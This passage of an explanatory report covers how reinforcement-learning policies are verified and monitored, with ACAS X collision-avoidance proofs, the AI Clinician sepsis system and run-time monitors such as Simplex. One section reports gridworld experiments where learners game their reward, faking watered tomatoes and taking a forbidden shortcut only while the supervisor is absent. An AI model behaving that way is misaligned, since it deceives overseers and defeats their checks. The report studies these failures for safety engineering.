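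When von Essen and Giannakopoulou recomputed the table on finer grids with the same costs, the new policies alerted less and had more collisions. Their total cost was still better because they issued fewer alerts. As with the robot's crash penalty, the policy depends on the costs, and the same costs can produce a different balance between safety and interruptions on a new grid.

### Safe regions for 649 billion situations

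Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the developers of ACAS Xa to analyse a later version, run 13, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Its score table has two sub-tables, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points, which the system interpolates one after the other. The smaller one covers the horizontal geometry. Each of its points can occur with 928,125 combinations of climb rates, height difference and advisory status, so there are 648,591,384,375 situations to check.

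Proving each situation separately was impractical. The pilot may react sooner or later and climb harder than advised, so a proof for one situation would have to cover infinitely many possible futures. Even at one second per proof, a single computer would need about 20,000 years. Jeannin and colleagues instead proved one general theorem, with speeds and distances as symbols, and then inserted the numbers for each situation.

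The theorem is about safe regions. For each advisory, a formula describes the intruder positions from which no collision can occur if the pilot complies. Suppose both aircraft fly level and approach head-on, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot reacts immediately and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. Speeding up costs her about 39 feet compared with an instant climb, so after t seconds she has gained 25t − 39 feet. Let r be the horizontal distance in feet and v the closing speed in feet per second. The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after (r − 500)/v seconds, and by then the intruder must be more than 100 feet below. If it starts h feet above her, the climb is safe when

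h < 25 (r − 500)/v − 139

At a distance of 16,500 feet and a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the limit is 361 feet. A pilot who climbs faster ends up further above the intruder, so the formula only needs to consider the slowest permitted climb. It assumes that the aircraft are far enough apart for the pilot to reach the full climb rate before they meet. The complete version adds cases for shorter distances, other advisories and delayed reactions.

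Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no collision can occur as long as every advisory satisfies its formula. Checking a table entry then takes a little arithmetic. At a million checks per second, a single processor would check all 649 billion situations in about a week.

The proof assumes that the system knows the positions and speeds exactly and that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. It also assumes that the pilot changes only her vertical speed and complies with advisories within a fixed delay and with at least a minimum acceleration. The comparison left out the online costs and one recently added advisory for encounters with several intruders.

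With a pilot delay of three seconds, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory was in 97.7% of the situations. Jeannin and colleagues do not report how many of these had a safe advisory. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion situations, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another one was. With no delay, 2.4% were counterexamples.

In one counterexample, the pilot was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above her, which was descending at the same rate. The aircraft were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without advice, they would have passed through the same height after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 feet apart. The table's advice to stop climbing led to a collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and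 the developers began to improve that part of the system.

Most counterexamples are probably less serious than this, because the model assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, while the real system would often correct it a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore also proves safe regions for advisories that a later advisory can still correct.

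The 2015 comparison covers only the grid points, and between them the system can issue an advisory that is not the best one at any surrounding grid point. Suppose "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 8 at one grid point, and "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "level off" 8 at the next. Halfway between, interpolation gives "climb" and "descend" 5 each and "level off" 8, so the system issues "level off". The safe regions hold for any position, so an engineer could use them to check such a point. To check every point between the grid points, she would also have to work out which advisories interpolation can produce in each cell.

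### Compressing the table

The table for ACAS Xu was too large for the computers on board. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version that engineers had already thinned out by a factor of 180. It still had 120 million grid points with five scores each, which took more than 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted a version that would run on existing hardware, and they considered 120 MB small enough. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of the grid points.

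A neural network with about 600,000 weights needed only 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's space. It was trained to copy the table, with no further reinforcement learning. The usual measure of error, the squared difference between the network's scores and the table's, did not work well enough, because small errors can change which advisory scores best. If the top two score 10.0 and 9.9, an error of 0.1 in each can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised the network more for underrating the best advisory or overrating another. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network kept from 72–74% to 90–94%. Over all grid points, including the many where no turn is needed, the network disagreed with the table at 2.02%, or about 2.4 million points.

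In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a collision probability of 1.27 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, and it alerted and reversed its advisories slightly less often. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network varying smoothly between grid points, whereas this table used the value at the nearest one. But the network took 50 times as long to compute an advisory.

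To make it faster, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Only one of them runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. The first set performed worse, and it took two changes in training to bring it close to an updated version of the table. In ten million simulated encounters, the results were:

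| Version | Collisions | Alerts | Reversals | Interrupted alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Without the jump in scores | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Also trained with online costs | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The jump came from a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course for a near miss. The penalty applied only within a sharply bounded band of states. A network is a continuous function, so it reproduces such a boundary poorly, and because its weights are shared, training it to fit the boundary also made its scores less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output.

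The other problem was a side effect of their error measure, which had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so the online costs were no longer large enough to change the decision. They retrained the networks to preserve the advisory that was best after these costs. The final networks had more reversals than the table but did better on the other measures, although the difference in collisions is so small that it may be due to chance.

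### What Reluplex checked

Simulation covers only the encounters someone samples. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a solver that gives exact answers to questions about networks with ReLU neurons, and tested it on the prototype ACAS Xu networks. They report that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each neuron as separate variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent with each other. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on the solver to verify convolutional networks, Reluplex corrects these inconsistencies as it runs and splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when it has to.

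Reluplex can check whether y is ever positive in the two-neuron network from the last section when x is between −1 and 1. It might begin with x = 0 and an output of 2 for the first neuron, which makes y equal to 0.5. But that neuron must output 0 when x is 0. Changing its output to 0 makes y negative, and raising x to 2 puts x outside the permitted range. If the repairs keep failing, the solver splits on the neuron and finds no solution in either case, which proves that y is never positive in that range.

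The aircraft properties had the same form. One required the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and another required it to advise a strong right turn if the intruder comes from the left. A successful proof covers every input in the stated range, including those between the grid points. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) still call these properties "sanity checks", because a sensible turn now doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart.

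Irfan, Julian and colleagues looked for exceptions more systematically in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained networks on the table of an early ACAS sXu prototype. The networks took up 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the table, and gave the same advisory in 94.4% of the table's states. The researchers then grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes and used Marabou, a later verifier that shares several developers with Reluplex, to check whether the network gave that advisory everywhere in each box.

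The check covered about 1% of the boxes, chosen at random, for 45 networks. The advisory held in 99.66% of the volume in the median network, but in only 67% in the worst one. Every network had some exceptions. An exception is not necessarily dangerous, since a weak left turn may be as safe as a strong one. Determining whether it is dangerous requires following the encounter to its end.

### Following whole encounters

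Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. They computed a table for each system by dynamic programming and trained neural networks on the tables.

Their closed-loop check resembles the forward search through a finite model, with small regions (cells) in place of single states. A network verifier first finds all the advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell. The program starts from all the cells in which an encounter can begin, and computes every cell the aircraft could occupy after one second, two seconds, and so on. It stops when the set includes a collision or no longer changes. Because the program counts a cell as reached even if the aircraft can enter only a corner of it, the set is an over-approximation. If it contains no collision, the system is safe, but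 a collision in the set does not prove that the system is unsafe.

The method also ignores probabilities, so a single possible collision prevents a proof, however unlikely it is. The pilot model used to build the tables allowed such collisions, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume more predictable flying. For VerticalCAS, they considered only intruders in level flight. If the pilot accelerated as expected, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when they passed. The proof still held, by a margin of one foot, when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but it failed at 6.

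The networks had a flaw that appeared when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. If the intruder was slightly above, the network advised a descent. A pilot still following an earlier instruction to climb could pass above the intruder, and the network would then advise climbing. These reversals could continue until the aircraft collided. After the researchers added a rule that allowed at most one reversal, they could prove safety with the delay as well.

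Verifying HorizontalCAS for a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 185 for the intruder, took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. With exact turn rates, the proof guaranteed that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart. A small deviation in the turn rates made collisions reachable, so Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table, and trained new networks. These were provably safe with deviations up to 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. The researchers found no proof of safety with position errors of 5%, or with an intruder as fast as the protected aircraft.

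### The same analysis for table and network

Irfan and colleagues applied this method both to the ACAS sXu prototype networks and to the table behind them, with speeds of 186 and 142 feet per second. This is the most direct comparison of the two forms. The figures are the horizontal distances in feet that the analysis could guarantee, and 500 are required:

| Deviation in turn rates (degrees per second) | Table, any encounter | Networks, any encounter | Table, same height from the start | Networks, same height from the start |
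|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 781 | 1,000 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 819 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 475 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 485 | 922 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 460 | 820 |

Wherever the method could prove the table safe, it could also prove the networks safe, and in several cases it succeeded only for the networks. The last two sections might have suggested the opposite. Each figure is a lower limit, and a low one may only mean that the analysis included many impossible encounters, so the result doesn't establish that the networks are safer. It also covers only one pair of constant speeds. But it shows that networks with exceptions in their individual decisions can still keep the aircraft apart, at least under these assumptions.

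### Collisions at other speeds

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the prototype's 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. They tried to cover all speeds, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and up to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed perfect sensors, advisories that take effect immediately, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the networks.

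They put a rounding step in front of the networks so that only a finite number of different inputs could reach them. They could then query the networks input by input, as COOL-MC does with a finite model, which in effect turns the networks back into a large table.

Bak and Tran searched backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions where the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. If repeating this step leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in that collision. They then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

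They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, which started to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way in time. In a more worrying one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back into that path. A third collision took 159 seconds to find. A few seconds before impact, the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range for that angle, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

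A 32-minute check proved the rounded system safe when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 feet per second or more. At 964 feet per second, a collision was possible with the original networks. For the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used with HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute. The earlier proofs and the new collisions do not contradict each other, because a proof for one pair of speeds does not cover other speeds, and a proof for the rounded system does not cover the original networks.

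Random simulation would have found few of these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated aircraft meeting at different heights, they found one collision in about 21 million encounters. In 150 million such encounters, no collision involved a protected aircraft faster than 343 feet per second.

In their title they attribute the failures to compression, but they analysed only the networks. The table might fail in some of the same encounters, particularly when a slow aircraft starts to turn too late, because the networks learned from a table with the same limited range. The switch at 180 degrees looks more like a result of replacing the table with a network. The HorizontalCAS and ACAS sXu networks take the intruder's position as two distances instead of a distance and an angle, which removes the jump at 180 degrees.

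### Which form was easier to check?

The studies examined different versions under different assumptions, so their results can't be combined into a single verdict. Set side by side, they cover the following:

| What was checked | Table | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Every grid point | ACAS Xa, against proved safe regions | ACAS Xu, for agreement with the table |
| Single decisions between grid points | Left open for ACAS Xa in 2015 | ACAS Xu and sXu prototypes, for chosen regions |
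| Probability of a collision | Early ACAS X, by model checking and simulation | ACAS Xu, by simulation |
| Whole encounters at fixed speeds | ACAS sXu prototype | ACAS sXu prototype, VerticalCAS, HorizontalCAS |
| Whole encounters at all speeds | Not attempted in these studies | ACAS Xu prototype, with collisions found |

Being able to list every entry helped most with the first row. It helped much less with whole encounters, because the aircraft move continuously and the analysis has to divide the space into cells for both the table and the network. But compressing the table into a network did add new places for errors, and the developers needed several rounds of training to remove the errors found in simulation.

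The ACAS Xu networks have become a common benchmark for network verifiers, and *Conv-Reluplex* still cites them in 2026 as evidence that the approach holds promise for real networks. Proving properties of these networks faster is useful for verification, but it doesn't remove the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

A network can also be trained without a table. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small one directly by reinforcement learning in a simplified game where the intruder tries to hit the other aircraft. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cells and identified 185,000 critical ones, in which the wrong action can make a later collision unavoidable. They could verify the network in only 21,400 of these, and more than 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. In a random sample of encounters,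 only 9.9% entered a critical cell, so most test flights would not have reached the states where the network was failing.

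## What can still go wrong with a policy checked in every state?

An exhaustive check proves a statement about a model. The engineer's proof that a robot going slowly crashes in fewer than 0.5% of its runs applies only to the eight rows she had written down, the requirement she had typed in, and the table as it stood that day. If any of these is wrong, her proof is still valid, but the real robot may crash too often.

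### States that hide a difference

Suppose the floor at the gate is wet on one day in ten, but the model doesn't include this and the robot's sensors can't detect it. Going slowly then leads to a crash with probability 0.0005 on dry days and 0.0055 on wet ones. The average is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.001, which matches the model. The check gives a crash probability of 0.0011 per run, which is correct for the year as a whole. But on a wet day the crash probability per run is 0.0055/0.901 = 0.0061, above the limit of 0.005.

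An engineer who merges two states on purpose can give the merged state an interval that covers both. Here she doesn't know that there are two states, and she won't find out by collecting more data, because the average stays at 0.001 however often the robot tries. She might notice if she looked at the dates of the crashes, since more than half of them fall on a tenth of the days.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, provide a measured example. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated vehicle to a goal, past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. The network reads 48 sensor values. For the model checker PRISM, they reduced each situation to the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and they estimated the transition probabilities from 5,000 trials. They also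 tested the vehicle directly, from random starting points and from points 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

| Requirement | Model check | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.4% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 17.5 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 5.8% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

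The model check agrees fairly well with the random tests, but both average over all starting points. Near the obstacle, the vehicle misses two of the three requirements. The shortfall in reaching the goal could be due to chance, since 250 trials give a margin of error of about six percentage points. The extra time in unsafe zones is a larger difference.

### Probabilities that are wrong

Confidence intervals account for the error that comes from a limited number of tries, but not for a fault in how the engineer collected the data. If a crash sometimes cuts the power before the robot can log it, her estimate of the crash rate will be too low, and more tries will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

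A sensitivity analysis shows how much such an error would matter. If c is the probability of a crash at each attempt and b the probability of being sent back to Start, the crash probability of a run is

x = c / (1 − b)

For "slow", c is 0.001 and b is 0.099. Doubling c doubles the result from 0.0011 to 0.0022, while doubling b raises it only to about 0.0012. The probability of getting from Start to Gate doesn't affect it. The engineer should therefore focus on measuring c. The robot would break the limit only if c were above 0.0045, and for that, more than three quarters of all crashes would have to be missing from the log.

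An interval MDP covers errors that occur together, which varying one number at a time can miss. If c may be as high as 0.003 and b as high as 0.2, the worst case is 0.003/0.8 = 0.00375, and "slow" still passes. But wider intervals would make even a safe policy fail the check. Neither method can vary what the model leaves out, such as the wet floor.

### Requirements that leave something out

In their safety analysis, Imrie and colleagues found that spending about 20 steps or more in unsafe zones could put the vehicle's cargo at substantial risk, so their requirement limits this time on every mission. However, they used PRISM to compute the average time across missions. If the vehicle spent no steps in unsafe zones on half of its missions and 35 steps on the other half, the average would be 17.5 and the check would pass, although half of the missions broke the limit.

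Their formulas also contain a mistake. They number a collision as condition 2 and arrival at the goal as condition 3, but the printed properties require condition 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and condition 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. Read literally, these properties require the vehicle to collide in most missions and seldom arrive. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably only a printing error. But a model checker would have accepted the formulas as printed, because it has no information about what the condition numbers stand for.

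### The right answer to the wrong reward

A wrong reward can make a policy unsafe even when the model is perfect and the learner has explored everything. From Start, going slowly takes 0.144 more steps on average than going fast and lowers the crash probability by 0.0093, which is about 15.5 extra steps for each crash avoided. Each step reduces the return by 1, so the crash penalty K is the number of extra steps the designer will accept to prevent one crash. If K is below about 15.5, "fast" is optimal.

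A designer might pick K = 10, which makes a crash ten times as bad as a step. Dynamic programming then fills in the table correctly, but the robot crashes in about one run in 96. Checking every entry against the Bellman equation finds no errors. The designer can read every reward in the model, but she still has to decide whether avoiding a crash is worth ten steps or ten thousand.

A separate limit on crashes catches this error, provided somebody has thought of writing one. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test problems around this gap. Each takes place on a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells and has a reward that the learner sees, along with a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Most steps cost 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In four of the problems, both of the learning programs they tested, A2C and Rainbow, earned high rewards and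 did poorly on the hidden score:

| Problem | What earns reward | What the designers wanted | What both programs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Entering an arrow tile clockwise | Laps around the track | To step back and forth on a tile |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Watered tomatoes | To stand in a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Side effects | Reaching the goal | Reaching it without pushing a box where it gets stuck | To ignore whether the box could be moved back |
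| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, with a penalty of 30 for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present | Never taking the shortcut | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |

In the boat race, entering an arrow tile gives a reward of 3 and each step subtracts 1. An agent that steps back and forth for 100 steps enters the tile 50 times and gets 150 − 100 = 50, the same as for sailing properly, without completing a lap. Using a table instead of the small neural networks would not have helped. In the other three problems, the unwanted behaviour has the highest reward, so an exactly solved table would contain it too. In the boat race, the two behaviours tie, so the table could contain either.

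Leike and colleagues point out that a learner gets more reward by overcoming most other difficulties, but not by correcting a fault in the reward itself. More training or fuller exploration therefore won't repair that fault.

### Changes after the check

Bragg and Habli (2018) write in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that a traditional safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use) rests on predictions about the system and its environment. The safety case is valid only while those predictions hold, and engineers have to revisit it when they no longer do. If the gate wears until going slowly causes a crash once in 200 tries, the robot's crash probability rises from the 0.0011 calculated in the old check to 0.0055.

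A small change to the environment can make a policy fail. In another of the gridworlds, Leike and colleagues trained the programs to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and then moved the bridge by one cell. The reward for reaching the goal was 50, but in the changed world Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. In some runs the agent headed straight for the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. An exact table for the old map would have been no better a basis for choosing actions on the new one.

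The policy may also change while the environment stays the same. If K is 100 and the robot keeps learning after the check with a constant step size of 0.1, a single crash while going slowly is enough to give "fast" the higher entry in the table, as in the earlier Q-learning example. If the robot always takes the action with the higher entry, it then goes fast at least until it crashes again, because the entry for "slow" stays the same and only a crash can push the entry for "fast" below it. During this time, its crash probability is 0.0104 per run, twice the limit.

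The engineer can prevent this by freezing the table, or by repeating the check whenever an update changes the best action in some state. Repeating the check takes no noticeable time for the robot. For a model that takes a day to check, she would have to collect the updates, check them together, and keep the old table in use until the new one passes.

### Faults in the software that reads the table

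The program that looks up the action can contain mistakes as well. If it numbers the actions from 0 and the table numbers them from 1, it may return "fast" where the table stores "slow". The program may also change the actions on purpose. The aircraft system ACAS X adjusts its stored scores during flight, and the 2015 comparison with safe regions left these adjustments out.

Leike and colleagues include a related problem, in which a learner on its way to a gold coin can drink whisky for a small reward but then acts at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used the Q-learning update, which values each state as if the learner could follow the best policy from there. It learned to avoid the whisky when it used Sarsa, an update based on the action the learner actually takes next.

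The same fault would make the robot's policy unsafe even if its table were safe. If the table lists "slow" but the software picks at random 90% of the time, the robot goes fast on 45% of its attempts, and the crash probability rises from 0.0011 to 0.0054. Because the table is finite, the engineer can check for such faults in every state. She runs the finished software on each state, often enough to notice any randomness, and compares its actions with the table. This doesn't test the sensors that detect which state the robot is in.

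### The AI Clinician

Several of these problems came up in a medical system for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure that often follows with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a tabular policy for choosing these doses.

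The researchers took the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital and divided them into four-hour blocks, each with 48 variables such as blood pressure and age. A clustering algorithm sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, each of which became a state. Two more states stood for death and discharge. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting, set a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and used policy iteration with γ = 0.99 to find the optimal policy. They built 500 such models from different samples and chose the one whose policy had the best lower confidence bound on the remaining records.

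The data were thin for a model of this size. The 13,666 training admissions, with about 14.4 blocks each, contain roughly 197,000 transitions, or about ten for each of the 18,750 state-action pairs. A pair needs 299 transitions for a 95% chance of showing an outcome of probability 0.01 at least once. The researchers excluded transitions seen fewer than five times to keep the policy to treatments that doctors had often used. If this rule applied to each next state separately, it would also have removed death from a treatment's possible outcomes even if patients had died after that treatment four times.

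They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced plans for trials in British hospitals.

No patient had been treated on the system's advice, so the estimate had to come from old records. Each record received a weight, the product over its steps of

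probability of the given dose under the AI policy / probability under the doctors' policy

For this calculation, the AI policy gave its recommended dose with probability 0.99 and the other 24 doses with a combined probability of 0.01. Suppose two records differ in only one decision, where one doctor gave the recommended dose and the other gave a dose that doctors chose just as often. If the 0.01 is divided evenly, the first record gets about 2,400 times as much weight as the second. The estimate therefore depends mainly on patients whose doctors did almost exactly what the AI Clinician would have advised.

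Roughly converting these values to death rates shows how optimistic the result is. After 14 steps, discounting reduces the reward for survival to about 88. A value of 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to these patients' observed hospital death rate of 16.4%. A value of 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, which would be an extraordinary improvement from adjusting two treatments.

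### Criticism and replies

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the weighting favours easy cases and largely ignores patients who died despite good care. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, who had received none. They added that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, so it isn't simply avoiding treatment. This explains the result, but it also means the method can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors, so a high score for the AI Clinician is weak evidence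 that it would save lives.

The four-hour blocks merge different states. A patient's blood pressure may collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within one block. Jeter and colleagues explain that the summary can then show normal pressure alongside the drug, and the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a compromise with the available data. Other variables are missing altogether. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* mentions fluid losses that no electronic record captures. Without them, a system can advise more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with fluid.

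The two groups also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues want it to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure, while Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which improving short-term measures led to worse survival. Writing out both reward functions in full would not settle which one is better for patients.

Some of the criticism is based on a different version of the system. Jeter and colleagues built their own from the data of 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and used one-hour blocks. They show a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours while this version's policy recommended no treatment. As Komorowski and colleagues object, one patient in a different model is weak evidence about the original.

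To defend their transition probabilities, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. (The original study reports 18.9% within 90 days, so the 22.5% and 18.9% figures presumably count different patients or outcomes.) This supports the model for the treatments doctors usually chose. In 237 of the 750 states, however, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time, so the simulation tests very little of what the model predicts for that treatment. In the same reply, they describe the system as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

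### Experts who read the entries

A doctor who spent a minute on each entry could read the whole table of 750 recommendations in under 13 hours. She would need to know which group of patients each state represents. A dose that suits the typical patient in a group may harm another. If the developers cluster new records, the groups change and she has to start again.

The reviewer may also have no correct answer to compare an entry with. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested how clinicians respond to safe and unsafe recommendations in a simulated ward, and an independent panel of specialists confirmed which ones were unsafe. The paper acknowledges the objection that sepsis treatment has no ground truth. A system that improves on current practice has to differ from it somewhere, so if the reviewer deletes every unusual entry, she removes the improvements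 along with the mistakes.

Experts can instead define what would be dangerous before they see the recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and examined the AI Clinician against them. The team included safety engineers and several of the system's developers. Once experts have written such hazards as rules about states and actions, a computer can apply them to every entry, even in a table too large for people to read. The rules cover only dangers that the experts thought of and that the recorded variables can express. For example, no rule could forbid the robot from going through the gate on a wet floor until the state included whether the floor was wet.

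## How are approximate policies monitored in safety-critical use?

A run-time monitor made up of a moisture sensor at the gate and a rule that reacts to it could make the robot stop on wet days, even if neither the robot's policy nor its model included the floor. Engineers depend on monitors most when the policy is a fitted function over too many states to check in advance. The monitor only has to check the state the system is currently in, however many states there are.

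Monitors differ in what they watch:

| What the monitor watches | Signal | Example of a threshold | Typical intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How improbable the input is, given the training data | Less probable than 99.9% of training inputs | Slow down or hand over control |
| The policy's uncertainty | Disagreement among several trained networks | One network predicts a large loss | Take the most cautious action |
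| The proposed action | Risk of that action, computed beforehand | Crash probability above 0.005 | Replace the action |
| The predicted outcome | Distance needed to stop, or estimated chance of a violation | Less room than the robot needs | Switch to a fallback controller |
| Performance over time | Crashes in the log | Strong evidence that the crash rate exceeds the limit | Withdraw the policy and check it again |

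### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain policies

Engineers fit a statistical model to the training readings from all sensors together and score each new input by how improbable it is. A monitor that only compares each reading with its own range would miss unusual combinations. For example, a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide might have one sensor for the distance to the left wall and another for the distance to the right. During training, each reading varied between 0.5 and 3.5 metres, and the two always added up to about 4. If both sensors now read 3 metres, each reading is within its range, but the pair is unlike anything in the training data. The robot may have reached a junction, or a sensor may have failed.

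The threshold usually comes from the training data. If the monitor raises an alarm for any input less probable than 99.9% of the training inputs, about one ordinary input in a thousand will cause a false alarm. At ten readings per second, that is a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring several improbable readings in a row before raising an alarm removes most of these false alarms but delays the response.

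*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises certification guidance for aircraft as requiring supervision of the environmental conditions during operation, including whether they match the training distribution. But a monitor that checks for this match can raise an alarm at a harmless input that is unfamiliar, such as a freshly painted wall, and miss a dangerous one that looks familiar, such as a corridor with a thin wire across it.

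The policy's own uncertainty is harder to measure, because a Q-value of −1.34 looks the same whether it is based on ten examples or ten million. A common method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where the networks have to extrapolate. In a new corridor, five networks might value "fast" at −1.0, −1.1, −1.2, −1.4 and −6.8, and all value "slow" at −1.5. A majority vote would choose "fast", but a cautious monitor would choose "slow" because one network predicts a large loss.

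### Handing over in time

A monitor that predicts what happens next can intervene before the policy does harm. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses this approach. An unverified complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. At every step, a verified monitor selects either this controller or a simple, verified fallback. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so it holds however badly the network performs.

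The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller early enough for it to prevent a crash. For example, a robot driving towards a wall at v = 2 metres per second that can brake at b = 1 metre per second squared needs v²/(2b) = 2 metres to stop. At 3 metres from the wall it could still stop, so a monitor that only compares these two distances leaves the network in control. But if the monitor checks every half second and the network accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until the next check, the robot is then 1.875 metres from the wall and moving at 2.5 metres per second. It needs 3.125 metres to stop, so the fallback controller can't prevent the crash.

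The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst the network could do before the next check. With T for the time between checks and A for the greatest acceleration, it may leave the network in charge only if the distance d satisfies

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

For the robot this is 1 + 0.125 + 3.125 = 4.25 metres, more than twice its stopping distance. Checking every tenth of a second reduces the required distance to 2.41 metres, so a faster monitor interferes less. Delays in the sensors and brakes also count towards T.

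In general, the monitor may leave the policy in charge only in states where, whatever the policy does before the next check, the fallback can still keep the system safe. This requirement resembles the third condition for a barrier function. A barrier function for a neural network requires engineers to know which action the network takes, whereas Simplex allows for every action the hardware can carry out. This makes the proof easier but the monitor more cautious.

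### Shields

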